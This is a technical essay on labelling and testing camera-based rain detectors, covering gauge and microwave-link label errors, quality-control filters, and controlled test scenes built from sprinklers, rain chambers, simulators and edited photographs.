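The split between training and test images needs checking too. All 227 videos contributed to both sets. Training images from the same video are about 63 frames apart on average, or two seconds at 30 frames per second, so most test images have a nearly identical image in the training set. On this test, one of Ouattara and colleagues' best models had an F1 score of 0.99 for weather type. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false reports. On three outside datasets, the model scored 0.81, 0.90 and 0.98. Some of that drop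 may be due to labelling, because the outside datasets used their own definitions of each kind of weather.

### What the gauge measured

Labels can also come from an instrument, such as a rain gauge. The instrument's log is then the reference measurement, which is the independent record that an engineer treats as the truth. The log contains errors, which carry over into the labels.

The distance between the camera and the rain gauge is the easiest thing to check. *Evaluation of high-intensity rainfall observations from personal weather stations in the Netherlands* (Rombeek, Hrachowitz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Dutch weather service runs about one automatic station per 1,000 km². At that density, a camera is typically 12 to 16 km from the nearest station. Dutch rainfall measured over five-minute intervals stops being correlated between places about 10 km apart in summer and 50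 km apart in winter. An official gauge is therefore a poor guide to whether a summer shower is falling on a particular camera. Even nearby gauges can give conflicting readings, as two did in Haurum and colleagues' Aalborg study.

Personal weather stations, which hobbyists put up in their gardens, are much closer together. The Netherlands has about one per 9 km², so a typical camera is within a kilometre or two of one. But the instruments are cheap, and their placement isn't controlled. The Netatmo gauges that Rombeek and colleagues studied use a tipping bucket that registers 0.101 mm at a time. In drizzle of 0.3 mm per hour, the bucket takes 20 minutes to fill, and the gauge logs no rain until the bucket tips. A gauge with a 0.254 mm bucket, such as the Alecto station tested in the Delft thesis *Delft Measures Rain*, takes about 50 minutes.

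Gauge labels can also have the wrong time. A Netatmo gauge sends its count wirelessly about every five minutes. If the gauge loses its connection to its indoor unit, the software can assign the accumulated rain to the time it reconnects, when the sky may already be clear. It is better to label frames near the start and end of each shower by eye than to drop them all. Dropping them would also avoid these errors, but it would remove the images of drying roads, which show wetness without rain.

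Finally, a gauge can register water that did not fall as rain. Rombeek and colleagues list sprinklers, liquids added to the gauge and tilting among the causes of false high readings. Snow also causes errors because most of these gauges have no heater. During one freezing spell, a cluster of personal stations recorded almost nothing while the official station nearby recorded precipitation. Snow that settles in the funnel could later melt and register as rain on a dry day.

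### Comparing a gauge with its neighbours

A sprinkler usually wets one garden, while rain usually wets the whole district. de Vos, Leijnse and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Control for Crowdsourced Personal Weather Stations to Enable Operational Rainfall Monitoring*, published a set of checks for personal stations that needs no official gauge or radar. The check that matters most here is the high-influx filter, which looks for a station that collects far more water than those around it. With the original settings, as *Delft Measures Rain* lists them, it works like this:

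1. List all other stations within 10 km.
2. For each five-minute interval, make sure that at least five of them supplied a reading.
3. Take the median *M* of those readings. Because the median is the middle value, one or two faulty neighbours have little effect on it.
4. If *M* is below a threshold *φ*_A of 0.4 mm, flag the station when its own reading is above a second threshold *φ*_B of 10 mm.
5. If *M* is higher, flag the station when its reading exceeds *M* × *φ*_B/*φ*_A, or 25 times the median.

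If one station reports 12 mm in five minutes while its neighbours are dry, the filter flags it. A lawn sprinkler delivering 20 mm per hour would put only 1.7 mm into the gauge in five minutes, and the filter would let that through. The Delft thesis points out that 10 mm in five minutes is equivalent to 120 mm per hour. With these settings, the filter should catch someone emptying a bucket into the funnel but will probably miss an ordinary sprinkler.

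The high threshold made sense for its original purpose, estimating rainfall totals. Rombeek and colleagues report that most of the readings that needed flagging were very large, and that changing the thresholds hardly affected the results. A false 1.7 mm is a small error in a rainfall total, but it makes a label that records only rain or no rain just as wrong as a false 17 mm would.

The Delft thesis tried a stricter *φ*_B of 2.54 mm, equivalent to about 30 mm per hour, but that would still miss the sprinkler in the example. A simpler rule seems better for labelling. An interval counts as doubtful whenever the station records rain and the median of its neighbours is zero, and someone then checks the video. If the video shows a real local shower, the label stays. If it shows a sprinkler, the label should change to "no rain", but the frames should stay in the training set because they show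 wetness without rain.

De Vos and colleagues applied all four of their checks to a year of hourly rainfall data from Amsterdam. The checks kept 88% of the data, which had a correlation of 0.82 with the reference rainfall. The stations still recorded 11.3% too little rain overall, but a general correction reduced this error to 0.2%. These figures describe rainfall amounts, so we can't use them to work out how many sprinkler readings the filter caught. Anyone can run an open-source version of the check, pypwsqc's *High Influx Filter*, on data from 134 Amsterdam stations.

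Rombeek and colleagues' results aren't much evidence about sprinklers either. The filter flagged at least one reading in only 0.5% of their rainfall records, and 93% of those cases followed a gap of at least 15 minutes in the data, which suggests a broken connection. But they studied only the heaviest rainfall in each season, when few people would be watering a lawn. The share of records flagged on dry summer evenings could be quite different.

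The filter needs five neighbouring stations to check a reading. More than 60% of Europe's Netatmo stations have that many within 10 km, but the rest do not. Rombeek and colleagues' version of the filter discards readings it cannot check, while the version in *A guide to using three open-source quality control algorithms for rainfall data* (El Hachem, Seidel and colleagues, 2024) keeps them. An unflagged reading in data processed with the second version may therefore not have been checked.

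A very local shower causes the opposite error, because it can soak one garden and miss every station a few kilometres away. El Hachem and colleagues advise comparing only close neighbours when the time steps are short, but a smaller radius leaves fewer stations to compare. Rombeek and colleagues used the five nearest stations, which were 5.4 km away on average.

The checks can also miss an obvious fault. In Amsterdam data from January 2018, El Hachem and colleagues found that de Vos and colleagues' method had not removed a station that recorded more than 30 mm of rain in a day, a total very different from those of the other stations. The high threshold may be the reason, since 30 mm can accumulate over a day without any five-minute reading above 10 mm.

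If leaves or insects block a gauge and stop its bucket from tipping, frames of real rain get the label "no rain", which teaches the classifier to ignore falling drops. A companion filter flags a station that records nothing for half an hour while the median of its neighbours is above zero. Rombeek and colleagues found at least one such flag in 5.8% of their records, so in heavy rain this fault was much more common than a false high reading.

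### Microwave links and wet antennas

Mobile phone networks send data between masts by microwave, and rain along the path weakens the signal. The loss per kilometre, *k*, depends on the rain rate *R* through

*k* = *aR*^*b*,

where *a* and *b* are known constants for a given frequency and *b* is close to 1. Phone companies already operate thousands of these links, so they offer a cheap record of rain in places with few gauges. But water on the antenna's cover weakens the signal too. On a link shorter than 10 km and below 20 GHz, rain of 1 mm per hour costs at most 1 decibel. A film of water that costs 1 decibel would therefore look like rain of at least 1 mm per hour along the whole path.

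Polz, Chwala and colleagues (2020), in *Rain event detection in commercial microwave link attenuation data*, trained a convolutional network to recognise rain in these signals, using 3,904 links across Germany:

1. They labelled each hour at each link from the German weather service's rainfall map, which combines radar with gauges. An hour counted as rainy if the average along the link's path was at least 0.1 mm.
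2. They trained the network on 800 randomly chosen links from May to August 2018. Only 5–10% of the hours were rainy, so they discarded dry hours at random until the two classes were equal.
3. The network received three hours of signal (the hour in question and the two before it) and produced a score from 0 to 1. They counted a score above 0.82 as rain.
4. They tested it on the other 3,104 links in April and on all 3,904 in September.

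The network detected 74% of rainy hours in April and 77% in September. Its false alarm rate, the share of dry hours it classified as rainy, was 3% in both months. An older method, which looks for strong fluctuations in the signal, detected slightly more of the rain but had a false alarm rate of more than 20%. Most of the rainy hours the network missed had only light rain. It detected 90% of hours with at least 0.6 mm of rain, but only 61% of rainy hours with less.

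Even a 3% false alarm rate is a problem when using these links to label camera footage. If 5% of hours are rainy and the network detects 76% of them, then in 1,000 hours it reports rain correctly in 38 and wrongly in about 28. More than two-fifths of the "rain" labels would be wrong, although Polz and colleagues note that some apparent false alarms may be errors in the rainfall map.

Polz and colleagues correct for wet antennas, but only after the network has classified the signal as rain. The correction adjusts the amount of rain, so it cannot remove a false detection caused by dew or a drying antenna cover. The hourly labels may make these errors more common. If a shower ends at ten past the hour, the whole hour still counts as rainy, so the training data include the signal from a drying antenna labeled as "rain".

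Øydvin, Graf and colleagues (2024) later used finer labels in *A simple feedforward artificial neural network for high-temporal-resolution rain event detection*, where they trained two small networks to classify single minutes. The labels came from rain gauges up to 5 km from the link for one network and from radar for the other. The team trained each network on 26 links, tested both on 843, and scored them with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The table gives the median scores.

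| Network | Scored against gauges | Scored against radar |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on gauges | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Trained on radar | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Each network outperformed the other when tested against the kind of reference it had learned from. Gauge and radar records differ on when it is raining, and the networks had learned that difference. A rain detector that scores well against one gauge may likewise have learned some of that gauge's quirks. Both networks outperformed Polz and colleagues' network on most links. In one ten-hour example, that older network marked several dry breaks as part of one long rainy period, and Øydvin and colleagues attribute this to its hourly training.

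They also changed how they balanced the classes. They discarded only dry minutes that were more than 30 minutes from any rain, instead of discarding dry minutes at random, which kept the short breaks within a wet spell in the training data. The same change would help a camera-based classifier, because roads are usually wet in the minutes after rain. In the 10,000-frame example, randomly discarding frames without rain until 2,000 were left, to match the 2,000 rainy ones, would keep only about 75 of the 300 frames that show a wet scene without rain.

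### Counting the combinations

Once the labels are reliable, the remaining question is which scenes the training set contains. Cross-tabulation answers it by counting the images in every combination of label and circumstances. For a rain detector, the useful circumstances are wetness, sky, site, camera and hour of day. The following invented set of 5,000 frames comes from two cameras:

| | Camera A, rain | Camera A, no rain | Camera B, rain | Camera B, no rain |
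|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet ground | 950 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Dry ground | 50 | 2,000 | 0 | 1,750 |

Of the 1,200 frames of wet ground in this set, 250 show no rain, and all 250 come from camera B, which never filmed rain. Totals that aren't split by camera hide this problem. A classifier could recognise camera B from the buildings in the background and always answer "no rain" there, and answer "rain" at camera A whenever the ground is wet. It would be right on 4,950 frames, or 99%, without detecting rain. It would also report rain when a sprinkler wet the road at camera A, and miss any rain at camera B.

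The empty cells are what make this possible. Training minimises an average penalty, which we can write as a sum over the cells of the table:

average penalty = Σ (*n*_c / *N*) × *L*_c.

Here *n*_c is the number of frames in cell *c*, *N* is the total number of frames, and *L*_c is the classifier's average penalty on that kind of scene. If *n*_c is zero, the cell's term is zero whatever the classifier would output there. The data then provide no direct information about that cell, so the classifier's output for it depends on what it learned from the other cells.

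Giving rare scenes more weight in training, a common remedy for unbalanced data, cannot make up for a combination of labels that has no images. Ouattara and colleagues use this remedy because road spray and water on the windscreen are rare in their images. They set the weights separately for each attribute, so the method can give more weight to all frames with wet ground and still not favour those in which no rain is falling.

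The number of separate occasions a cell represents also matters. Ouattara and colleagues' scheme has 1,008 possible combinations of precipitation, ground condition, sky, road spray and water on the windscreen, but only 227 videos. Each video supplied about 2,200 images on average, so a cell with 2,000 frames might show one street on one afternoon. Counting videos or days as well as frames reveals this. With so many combinations, it is easier to start by tabulating the label against one circumstance at a time, then add the camera or the hour wherever a cell looks suspiciously full or empty.

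Some empty cells are harmless because the combination hardly ever occurs, such as heavy rain on completely dry open ground. Empty cells are a concern when the combination is missing from the training set but common where the detector will work. For instance, footage recorded only in office hours will contain no lawns being watered at dawn. Nearly empty cells are also worth checking because they often contain mistakes. A few frames labelled as rain under a clear sky could come from a real sunshower, a badly timed gauge reading or a sprinkler.

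Most datasets don't record where the water came from, so a training set could have thousands of drying roads and no sprinklers without the labels showing it. Adding a column for the source of the water shows which of these scenes are missing. Someone may have to fill it in by hand, but only for the few hundred frames that matter.

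## Building test scenes in which water is present without rain

An engineer can count the training images to find which combinations of rain, wetness and water source are missing, then collect those scenes as a test. The most useful are hard negatives, which are scenes without rain that share many of its signs, such as a drying road or a lawn under a sprinkler. Testing on hard negatives shows how often the detector gives false alarms but not why, because a running sprinkler differs from an ordinary dry street in several ways at once. It puts drops in the air, darkens the ground and often runs at dawn. To find which cue causes the false alarms, the engineer has to vary these one at a time.

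### The four-cell design

The simplest test of this kind has two factors, falling water and wet ground, each either present or absent. The engineer collects an equal number of scenes for each of the four combinations and keeps everything else as similar as possible. In the invented result below, all the falling water is rain, and each figure is the share of scenes the detector classifies as rain.

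| | Wet ground | Dry ground |
|---|---|---|
| Falling water | 96% | 40% |
| No falling water | 71% | 2% |

Wet ground raises the rate from 40% to 96% (56 points) when water is falling and from 2% to 71% (69 points) when nothing is falling, for an average effect of 62.5 points. Falling water adds 25 points on wet ground and 38 on dry ground, for an average effect of 31.5 points, about half the effect of wetness.

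An ordinary accuracy score would hardly show the problem. A detector with these rates would be right on 95% of the 10,000 traffic-camera frames in the earlier example, but on only 66% of a test set with equal numbers of the four kinds of scene.

The two averages can also mislead unless they are read alongside all four rates. Suppose another detector reports rain in 96% of scenes with both falling water and wet ground, 5% of scenes with either one alone, and 2% of scenes with neither. It rarely reports rain unless both cues are present, like the earlier classifier that missed rain on dry ground and could still mistake a sprinkler for rain. Yet both average effects are 47 points, which could suggest that the detector weighs the two cues separately and equally.

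To test whether a sprinkler fools a detector, the design needs a third factor, the source of the falling water. Source matters only where water is falling, so this adds two cells instead of four:

| | Wet ground | Dry ground |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 96% | 40% |
| Sprinkler | 93% | 37% |
| No falling water | 71% | 2% |

The figure is only 3 points higher for rain than for a sprinkler, so the detector barely distinguishes between them. All the figures in the lower two rows are false alarm rates, because no rain is falling in those scenes. If the bottom row showed 3% and 2% while the sprinkler row stayed above 90%, the detector would be responding to falling water from any source.

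The same layout works for other sensors if the factors are chosen to suit them. For a microphone, the factors could be drops striking the housing and a steady background noise, such as wind or cicadas.

### Scenes that occur without staging

A fixed camera records all four cells of the first table as a shower passes. The street is dry before the shower, and for the first minute or two rain falls on mostly dry ground. The ground then becomes wet while the rain continues, and it stays wet after the rain stops. Clips taken within an hour or so show the same buildings in roughly the same light, so two of them can come close to a matched pair, meaning two scenes that differ in only one factor.

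Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Not Just Streaks*, collected 31,524 pairs of rainy and clear frames, taken 25 minutes apart on average, to train software that removes rain from pictures. They downloaded live webcam streams from around the world while it was raining and kept downloading after the rain stopped. Many of the clear frames probably show wet ground, but the team did not select for wetness, so someone would have to check. The pairs also come from only 101 videos, or about 312 pairs per video, so they show far fewer separate scenes than there are pairs.

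Ba and colleagues cropped the sky out of their images, which stops a detector from using grey cloud as a cue. They also discarded night scenes and frames with drops on the lens, so the dataset can't be used to test how a detector handles those. They determined whether it was raining by looking up each camera's location in an online weather service, which, like a distant gauge, may be wrong about a small shower.

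Brightness is the most likely giveaway in pairs like these, because clouds often thin as the rain stops. A detector could then get both frames right by reporting rain whenever the picture is dark. One check is to darken the rain-free frame until its average brightness matches the rainy frame's and see whether the detector's answer changes. Another is to include frames from just before the shower, when the street is dark but dry.

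Spray behind vehicles puts water in the air without rain. *REHEARSE-3D* (Raisuddin, Holmblad and colleagues, 2025) describes an existing dataset of such spray, SemanticSpray, recorded with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The recordings come from roads where rain had already stopped, so vehicles threw up all the spray. *REHEARSE-3D* lists the weather in SemanticSpray as "rain" in its comparison of datasets, and an engineer would need to correct that label before using the dataset to test a rain detector.

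Weather tags in public image collections also need checking. Hnewa and Radha (2020), in *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that several images tagged "rainy" in the driving dataset BDD100K showed clear or cloudy weather, and they picked out the truly rainy ones by hand. If any of the rejected images show wet roads, they could serve as ready-made hard negatives.

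Irrigation is easy to find because it follows a timetable. A parks department can say when the sprinklers on a verge will run, and a traffic camera may already film them. However, most of this footage will show early morning light and a clear sky, while most footage of rain shows neither. A detector that reports rain whenever the sky is grey would therefore pass the test without being able to recognise sprinklers. Adding footage of sprinklers under cloud and of sunshowers (rain that falls while the sun is out) would fix this. Sunshowers are rare, so it makes sense to search old footage for bright scenes filmed while a nearby gauge recorded rain.

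Location can also reveal the correct label, as it did with camera B in the earlier example. If every irrigation scene comes from one park, the engineer should run the detector on the same view during real rain. If it still outputs "no rain", its correct outputs under the sprinkler are not evidence that it can distinguish sprinkler water from rain.

A broader check is to blank out the air, the ground and any drops on the glass, then train a small classifier to predict a scene's cell from the rest of the picture. It should do no better than chance on places that were not in its training data. If it does better, the surroundings differ between cells in some way, and the engineer needs to find that difference before trusting the results.

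### Staging a sprinkler

Found scenes are realistic, but nobody controls when they occur or what else changes. With a sprinkler and a tripod, an engineer can fill the sprinkler cells in an afternoon and return for the rain cells later:

1. On a dry, overcast day, fix the camera in place and lock its exposure. Set out the sprinkler and hose, and film with the water off. This is the cell with neither falling water nor wet ground.
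2. Turn the water on. The first few seconds show falling water above dry ground. For a longer clip, let the water fall just in front of the camera, onto ground outside the picture, so that dry ground stays visible beyond it.
3. Keep filming until the ground in view is wet.
4. Turn the water off and wait for the last drops to land. The ground is now wet with nothing falling.
5. Leave the sprinkler where it is, switched off, and film the same view during real rain. The start of a shower gives rain on dry ground, and the rest gives rain on wet ground.

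On some days, the crew should wet the ground with buckets and film the wet scene first, so that the conditions don't always come in the same order. Otherwise, a change in the light over the afternoon could look like an effect of the water.

Step 5 deals with the most obvious giveaway, a visible hose. If a hose appears in every sprinkler scene and in no rain scene, a detector could use it to tell the two apart. A visible sprinkler head is legitimate evidence that the water isn't rain, but a detector that depends on it will fail when a hedge hides the sprinkler. The crew should therefore hide the equipment in about half of the scenes and compare the false alarm rates with and without it in view. They should also use several gardens and streets, and different sprinklers.

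Researchers who study drops on glass have worked out how to photograph good matched pairs. *Dual-Pixel Raindrop Removal* (2022) used a smartphone and a glass panel fixed to a solid tripod, with the panel 15 to 25 cm from the camera. The researchers photographed each scene through the clean panel, sprayed the panel with water and took the second picture by remote control. They used the same panel throughout because a different piece of glass would bend the light differently. This produced 82 good-quality pairs.

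*Rainy screens* (2020) moves the process indoors. A camera points through a pane of glass at a high-resolution screen while nozzles spray the pane. The screen can show any photograph, so real drops can appear in front of a sunny street, a snowy one or a dry car park. This suits a camera-based wiper control, where the two factors would be drops on the glass and a rainy scene behind it. The set-up doesn't reproduce mist in the air, and a classifier could respond to the flat screen itself. Showing rainy and dry photographs on the same screen, each with and without spray, would remove the second problem.

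The RainDS dataset comes close to a four-cell design. *Removing Raindrops and Rain Streaks in One Go* (Quan, Liang and Yang, 2021) introduced it, with images that contain rain streaks only, drops on the glass only, both, or neither. The real-world part has 248 such sets, according to *Unsupervised Network for Single Image Raindrop Removal* (2024). The dataset doesn't vary wet ground separately, but it could show whether a camera-based detector reacts more to streaks in the air or to drops on the lens.

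Testers can also stage road spray. *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) describes a machine, carried by an ordinary car, with a pump, a 100-litre tank and four spray modules with two nozzles each. It produces a repeatable corridor of spray for a following vehicle in any weather. Different nozzles change the size and density of the drops, and extra water pressure makes up for the missing airflow when the car is parked. On a clear day, the machine can expose a detector to heavy spray without rain. The modules on the leading car are visible, so some control scenes should show the same car with the pump off.

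A car wash is harder to turn into a matched pair because it adds brushes, foam and walls to the scene as well as water. The closest control is the same car in the same bay before the water starts. For a camera behind the windscreen, a low false alarm rate in a car wash may only mean that the detector recognises the brushes.

### Drop size and speed

How well a sprinkler stands in for rain depends partly on its drops. Raindrops range from a fraction of a millimetre to about 6 mm across. Each soon reaches a terminal speed, at which air resistance balances its weight. A standard approximation for still air is

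*v*ₜ = 9.65 − 10.3 e^(−0.6*D*),

where *v*ₜ is in metres per second and *D* is the diameter in millimetres. A drop from a sprinkler may not have time to reach this speed. If air resistance grows with the square of speed, a drop that starts from rest and falls a height *h* reaches

*v* = *v*ₜ √(1 − e^(−2*gh*/*v*ₜ²)),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². The table applies both formulas to a sprinkler whose jet peaks 2 m above the ground. The last column gives the greatest distance at which a drop is at least one pixel wide, for a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels (roughly a full-HD camera with an 88° view).

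| Diameter | Terminal speed | Speed after falling 2 m | Farthest distance at one pixel wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 2.0 m/s | 2.0 m/s | 0.5 m |
| 1 mm | 4.0 m/s | 3.8 m/s | 1 m |
| 2 mm | 6.5 m/s | 5.1 m/s | 2 m |
| 3 mm | 7.9 m/s | 5.4 m/s | 3 m |
| 5 mm | 9.1 m/s | 5.6 m/s | 5 m |

Small sprinkler drops land about as fast as raindrops of the same size, but large ones land more slowly. A 3 mm drop would have to fall about 7.5 m to reach 95% of its terminal speed. These speeds are calculated for vertical motion only. A real sprinkler also throws drops sideways, and its mix of drop sizes depends on the nozzle and the pressure, so a careful crew would measure the drops from its own sprinkler with a laser disdrometer.

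A single camera would struggle to tell raindrops from sprinkler drops by their speed. With an exposure of 1/100 of a second, a 3 mm raindrop 2 m away leaves a streak about 40 pixels long, and a sprinkler drop of the same size and at the same distance leaves one about 27 pixels long. But a slower drop closer to the lens can also leave a 40-pixel streak. The streak's width would help to determine the drop's distance, but here the streak is only 1.5 pixels wide, too narrow to measure well.

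Most raindrops are too small in the picture to form a visible streak. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, calculated how many drops covered a pixel or more for the camera used in the KITTI driving dataset. Only 1.24% did in rain of 50 mm per hour, and only 0.7% at 5 mm per hour. The rest blur together into a faint haze.

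That haze may distinguish rain from a sprinkler better than the streaks do. In the formula that Tremblay and colleagues use, the share of light that passes through rain is

e^(−0.312 *R*^0.67 *d*),

where *R* is the rain rate in millimetres per hour and *d* is the distance, which has to be in kilometres for the result to make physical sense. At 20 mm per hour, 200 m of rain removes about 37% of the light from a distant building. A sprinkler that delivers water at the same rate across 5 m of garden removes about 1%, although a nozzle that produces fine mist would remove more. A camera with a long view can therefore see distant buildings fade in rain and stay clear behind a sprinkler. A camera facing a garden wall has no such evidence. The test should include both kinds of view, because a detector that does well with a long view may fail at the wall.

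### Rain chambers

Car makers test cameras and lidar in artificial rain, in indoor chambers and on outdoor tracks. The water comes from nozzles, as in a sprinkler, so every frame recorded there is a hard negative for a detector meant to report only actual rain, even though the datasets usually label it "rain".

For the REHEARSE-3D dataset, Raisuddin and colleagues used recordings from CARISSMA, an outdoor track in Germany where mobile sprinklers produced artificial rain at 10, 25 and 50 mm per hour. The dataset has 143 sequences of about 300 lidar scans each, and 61% of the sequences contain artificial rain. A labelling program first marked the sprinklers, cars, pedestrians and other objects, then labelled every remaining point above the road as a raindrop. The "sprinkler" class therefore covers only the equipment, and the water is labelled "rain".

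Raisuddin and colleagues wanted to help software find and remove drops from lidar and radar data, so they didn't need to distinguish sprinkler water from rain. Their dataset also includes ordinary and thermal camera images, taken by day and by night, which an engineer could relabel as "no rain" and use as a test. The sprinklers are visible, so it would be important to check whether they also appear, switched off, in the dry sequences. If they don't, a classifier could tell which sequences have falling water from the sprinklers alone.

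None of these studies, nor any of the rain-detection studies described earlier, tested a trained rain detector on sprinkler or car-wash scenes and counted how often it reported rain. They therefore provide no false alarm rate that an engineer running such a test could use for comparison.

Artificial rain also differs measurably from natural rain. In *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) placed a laser disdrometer at 45 points under three nozzles, in an area 2.4 m wide and 7.2 m long. They compared the results with more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain, collected over a year in Zhengzhou, China. In natural rain, larger drops consistently fell faster. The artificial rain had too many small, slow drops, and the link between drop size and speed was close to that of natural rain at some points but weak at others. They suggest that the nozzles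 may have broken up the water too finely.

They summarised the match in a realism score. Each measurement is a grid that counts the drops in 32 size classes and 32 speed classes, and the calculation runs as follows:

1. Average the grids from natural rain of about the same intensity.
2. Compute the structural similarity, SSIM, between this average and the artificial rain's grid. Two identical grids score 1.
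3. Find *e*₁, the share of the artificial rain's occupied grid cells that are empty in the natural average, and *e*₂, the share in which the counts differ greatly.
4. Combine them as score = SSIM^*ξ* × (1 − *λ*₁*e*₁ − *λ*₂*e*₂), where *ξ*, *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are adjustable constants.

The two lengthwise paths that Xia and colleagues judged most suitable for testing scored only 0.43 and 0.46. The score depends on the chosen constants, so it is better for comparing paths than for measuring how unrealistic the rain was overall.

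The amount of water also varied between paths in the same lane, with average intensity at a single setting ranging from 6.4 to 15.8 mm per hour. Other facilities have similar problems. The table gives calibration results from the ROADVIEW project, as Xia and colleagues report them, for CARISSMA and for PAVIN, an indoor fog and rain platform in France.

| Facility | Intensity set (mm/h) | Average intensity measured (mm/h) |
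|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 |

Wind adds to the unevenness outdoors. Raisuddin and colleagues' map of CARISSMA at the 10 mm setting shows 8 to 14 mm per hour over the first 80 m and less than 2 mm per hour beyond that. A test report should therefore give the intensity measured in the camera's field of view rather than the control panel setting.

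Changing the intensity of artificial rain can also change the drops. Xia and colleagues cite a lidar test in which the number of points on a target fell as the rain grew heavier, then partly recovered at 120 mm per hour. The testers attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles. If a rain detector's false alarm rate jumps between two settings, the engineer should check whether the nozzles changed as well.

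Because of these differences, fine mist from a nozzle may make a sprinkler test too easy. A detector could distinguish the mist from rain but still mistake a sprinkler with larger drops for rain. Using several nozzles and reporting the false alarm rate for each would show whether this happens.

In an indoor facility, the building itself can also affect the detector's output. The PAVIN chamber is 30 m long, according to *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020), and no training image of a street will look much like it. A detector might output "no rain" because the image contains a wall or a ceiling. Real rain can't serve as a control inside the chamber, so the best alternative is to set up the same target objects outdoors under both a sprinkler and real rain, and compare the outputs with those from the chamber.

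### Simulated streets

A driving simulator can fill the cells of the four-cell table in minutes. In CARLA, a widely used free simulator, an engineer sets rainfall, puddles and road wetness separately, each from 0 to 100. CARLA's *Python API reference* states that raising the rainfall does not create puddles or make the road wet. The settings for a four-cell test could be:

| Scene | Precipitation | Precipitation deposits (puddles) | Wetness |
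|---|---|---|---|
| Falling water, wet ground | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Falling water, dry ground | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| No falling water, wet ground | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| No falling water, dry ground | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cloud, wind, fog and the position of the sun should stay the same in all four scenes. CARLA's weather presets do not hold these constant. In the values listed by Docs.rs' *carla 0.14.1*, "WetNoon" and "SoftRainNoon" both have puddles at 50 and differ in rainfall (0 and 30), but they also differ in cloud cover (5 and 20) and wind (10 and 30). Every preset with rain also has puddles at 50 or more, so the presets never show rain on dry ground.

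Puddles in the CARLA simulator always appear in the same places on a given map, so a classifier trained there could learn to check those spots. Testing on maps not used in training would reveal this. CARLA's documented weather settings affect only the ordinary colour camera, so they can't be used to test a lidar-based detector. They also can't limit falling water to a single garden, so someone simulating a sprinkler would have to build it as a separate visual effect, and the result would be only as realistic as that effect.

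NVIDIA's Omniverse documentation describes an extension in which the user sets the centre, radius and depth of each puddle. This avoids the fixed locations, but all the puddles are circular. *Realistic Rainy Weather Simulation for LiDARs in CARLA Simulator* (2023) adds standing water and tyre spray for lidar, and treats every spray droplet as a sphere 1 mm across. It calculates the depth of water on the road partly from the rain rate, so a user would presumably have to set the depth by hand to simulate spray from a wet road after the rain has stopped.

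### Adding rain and wetness to photographs

Photographs of real streets avoid the artificial look of a simulator, and software can add rain to them. Halder (2019), in *Physics Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain*, presented an early version of one method, which Tremblay and colleagues later extended. It works like this:

1. Estimate how far away each part of the photograph is, and add the haze produced by distant drops at the chosen rain rate.
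2. Simulate the positions and motion of all drops larger than 1 mm.
3. For each visible drop, pick a matching streak from a database of 20 streaks, each with 10 patterns of wobble, and stretch it to fit the drop's path.
4. Colour the streak with light from the surrounding scene. A drop gathers light from a field about 165° wide, much wider than a normal camera's view.
5. Blur the streak according to its distance from the focal plane and blend it into the photograph.
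6. Adjust the picture's overall brightness to match the original, as a camera's automatic exposure would.

Adding rain streaks to a clear photograph leaves the ground dry. Tremblay and colleagues point out that this is a shortcoming for a driving simulation. For a four-cell test, however, it provides the scene that is hardest to film, rain above dry ground. To add wetness, they used an image-translation network, which learns from separate collections of clear and rainy photographs to make one kind look like the other. The original photograph, the version with added streaks, the translated version and a version with both changes roughly fill the four cells.

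The match is only rough because the translation network also adds clouds and darkens the image. If the detector reports rain in the translated image, it may be reacting to the darker sky. Pasting the original sky back in and restoring the brightness can test this. If the output changes from rain to no rain, the sky or the brightness mattered more than the road.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust rendered rain. In a user study, people rated Tremblay and colleagues' rain up to 73% more realistic than that of earlier methods. Training on it also improved how vision software performed in real rain, by 21% for object detection. Hnewa and Radha chose not to test object detectors on synthetic rain because, in their experience, most simulation methods did not capture how real rain looks from a moving vehicle.

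As a simple control, the engineer can compare how often the detector reports rain in rendered scenes with both streaks and wetness and how often it does so in real rain. If it reports rain in 96% of the real scenes but only 55% of the rendered ones, the rendering lacks something the detector relies on, and a low rate in the streaks-only cell is weak evidence of how it responds to real streaks. If the two rates are close, the results in the other cells are more trustworthy, though the detector could still be reacting to traces of the editing.

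Drops on the windscreen can be added in a similar way. In *Raindrops on Windshield*, Soboleva and Shipitko (2021) give each drop a random position, a random size and one of three basic shapes. Their program copies the part of the photograph around that position, blurs it and bends it as a fish-eye lens would. It then pastes in a darkened copy to form the drop's edge, and the brighter copy on top. The drops therefore share a limited set of outlines and the same kind of dark rim, which a classifier could learn to recognise. *Unsupervised Network for Single Image Raindrop Removal* reports a large difference between real and generated drops in RainDS, because in real pictures the drops and the background lie at different focal distances. Its RainDS experiments therefore use only the real images.

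### Removing wetness and watching the answer

The reverse edit removes the wetness from a photograph of real rain to see whether the detector changes its answer. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) describes a test of this kind called SPIRE. Its main example is a classifier that detects tennis rackets in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with objects outlined by hand. Nearly all the photographs with a racket also show a person, so the classifier could rely on the person instead of the racket.

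SPIRE sorts the photographs into four groups: those with a racket and a person, only a racket, only a person, or neither. These correspond to the four cells of the rain test, with rain in place of the racket and wet ground in place of the person. For each photograph with both objects, the removal test covers the people with grey boxes and runs the classifier again. The answer should stay the same because the racket is still visible, but it changed 63% of the time.

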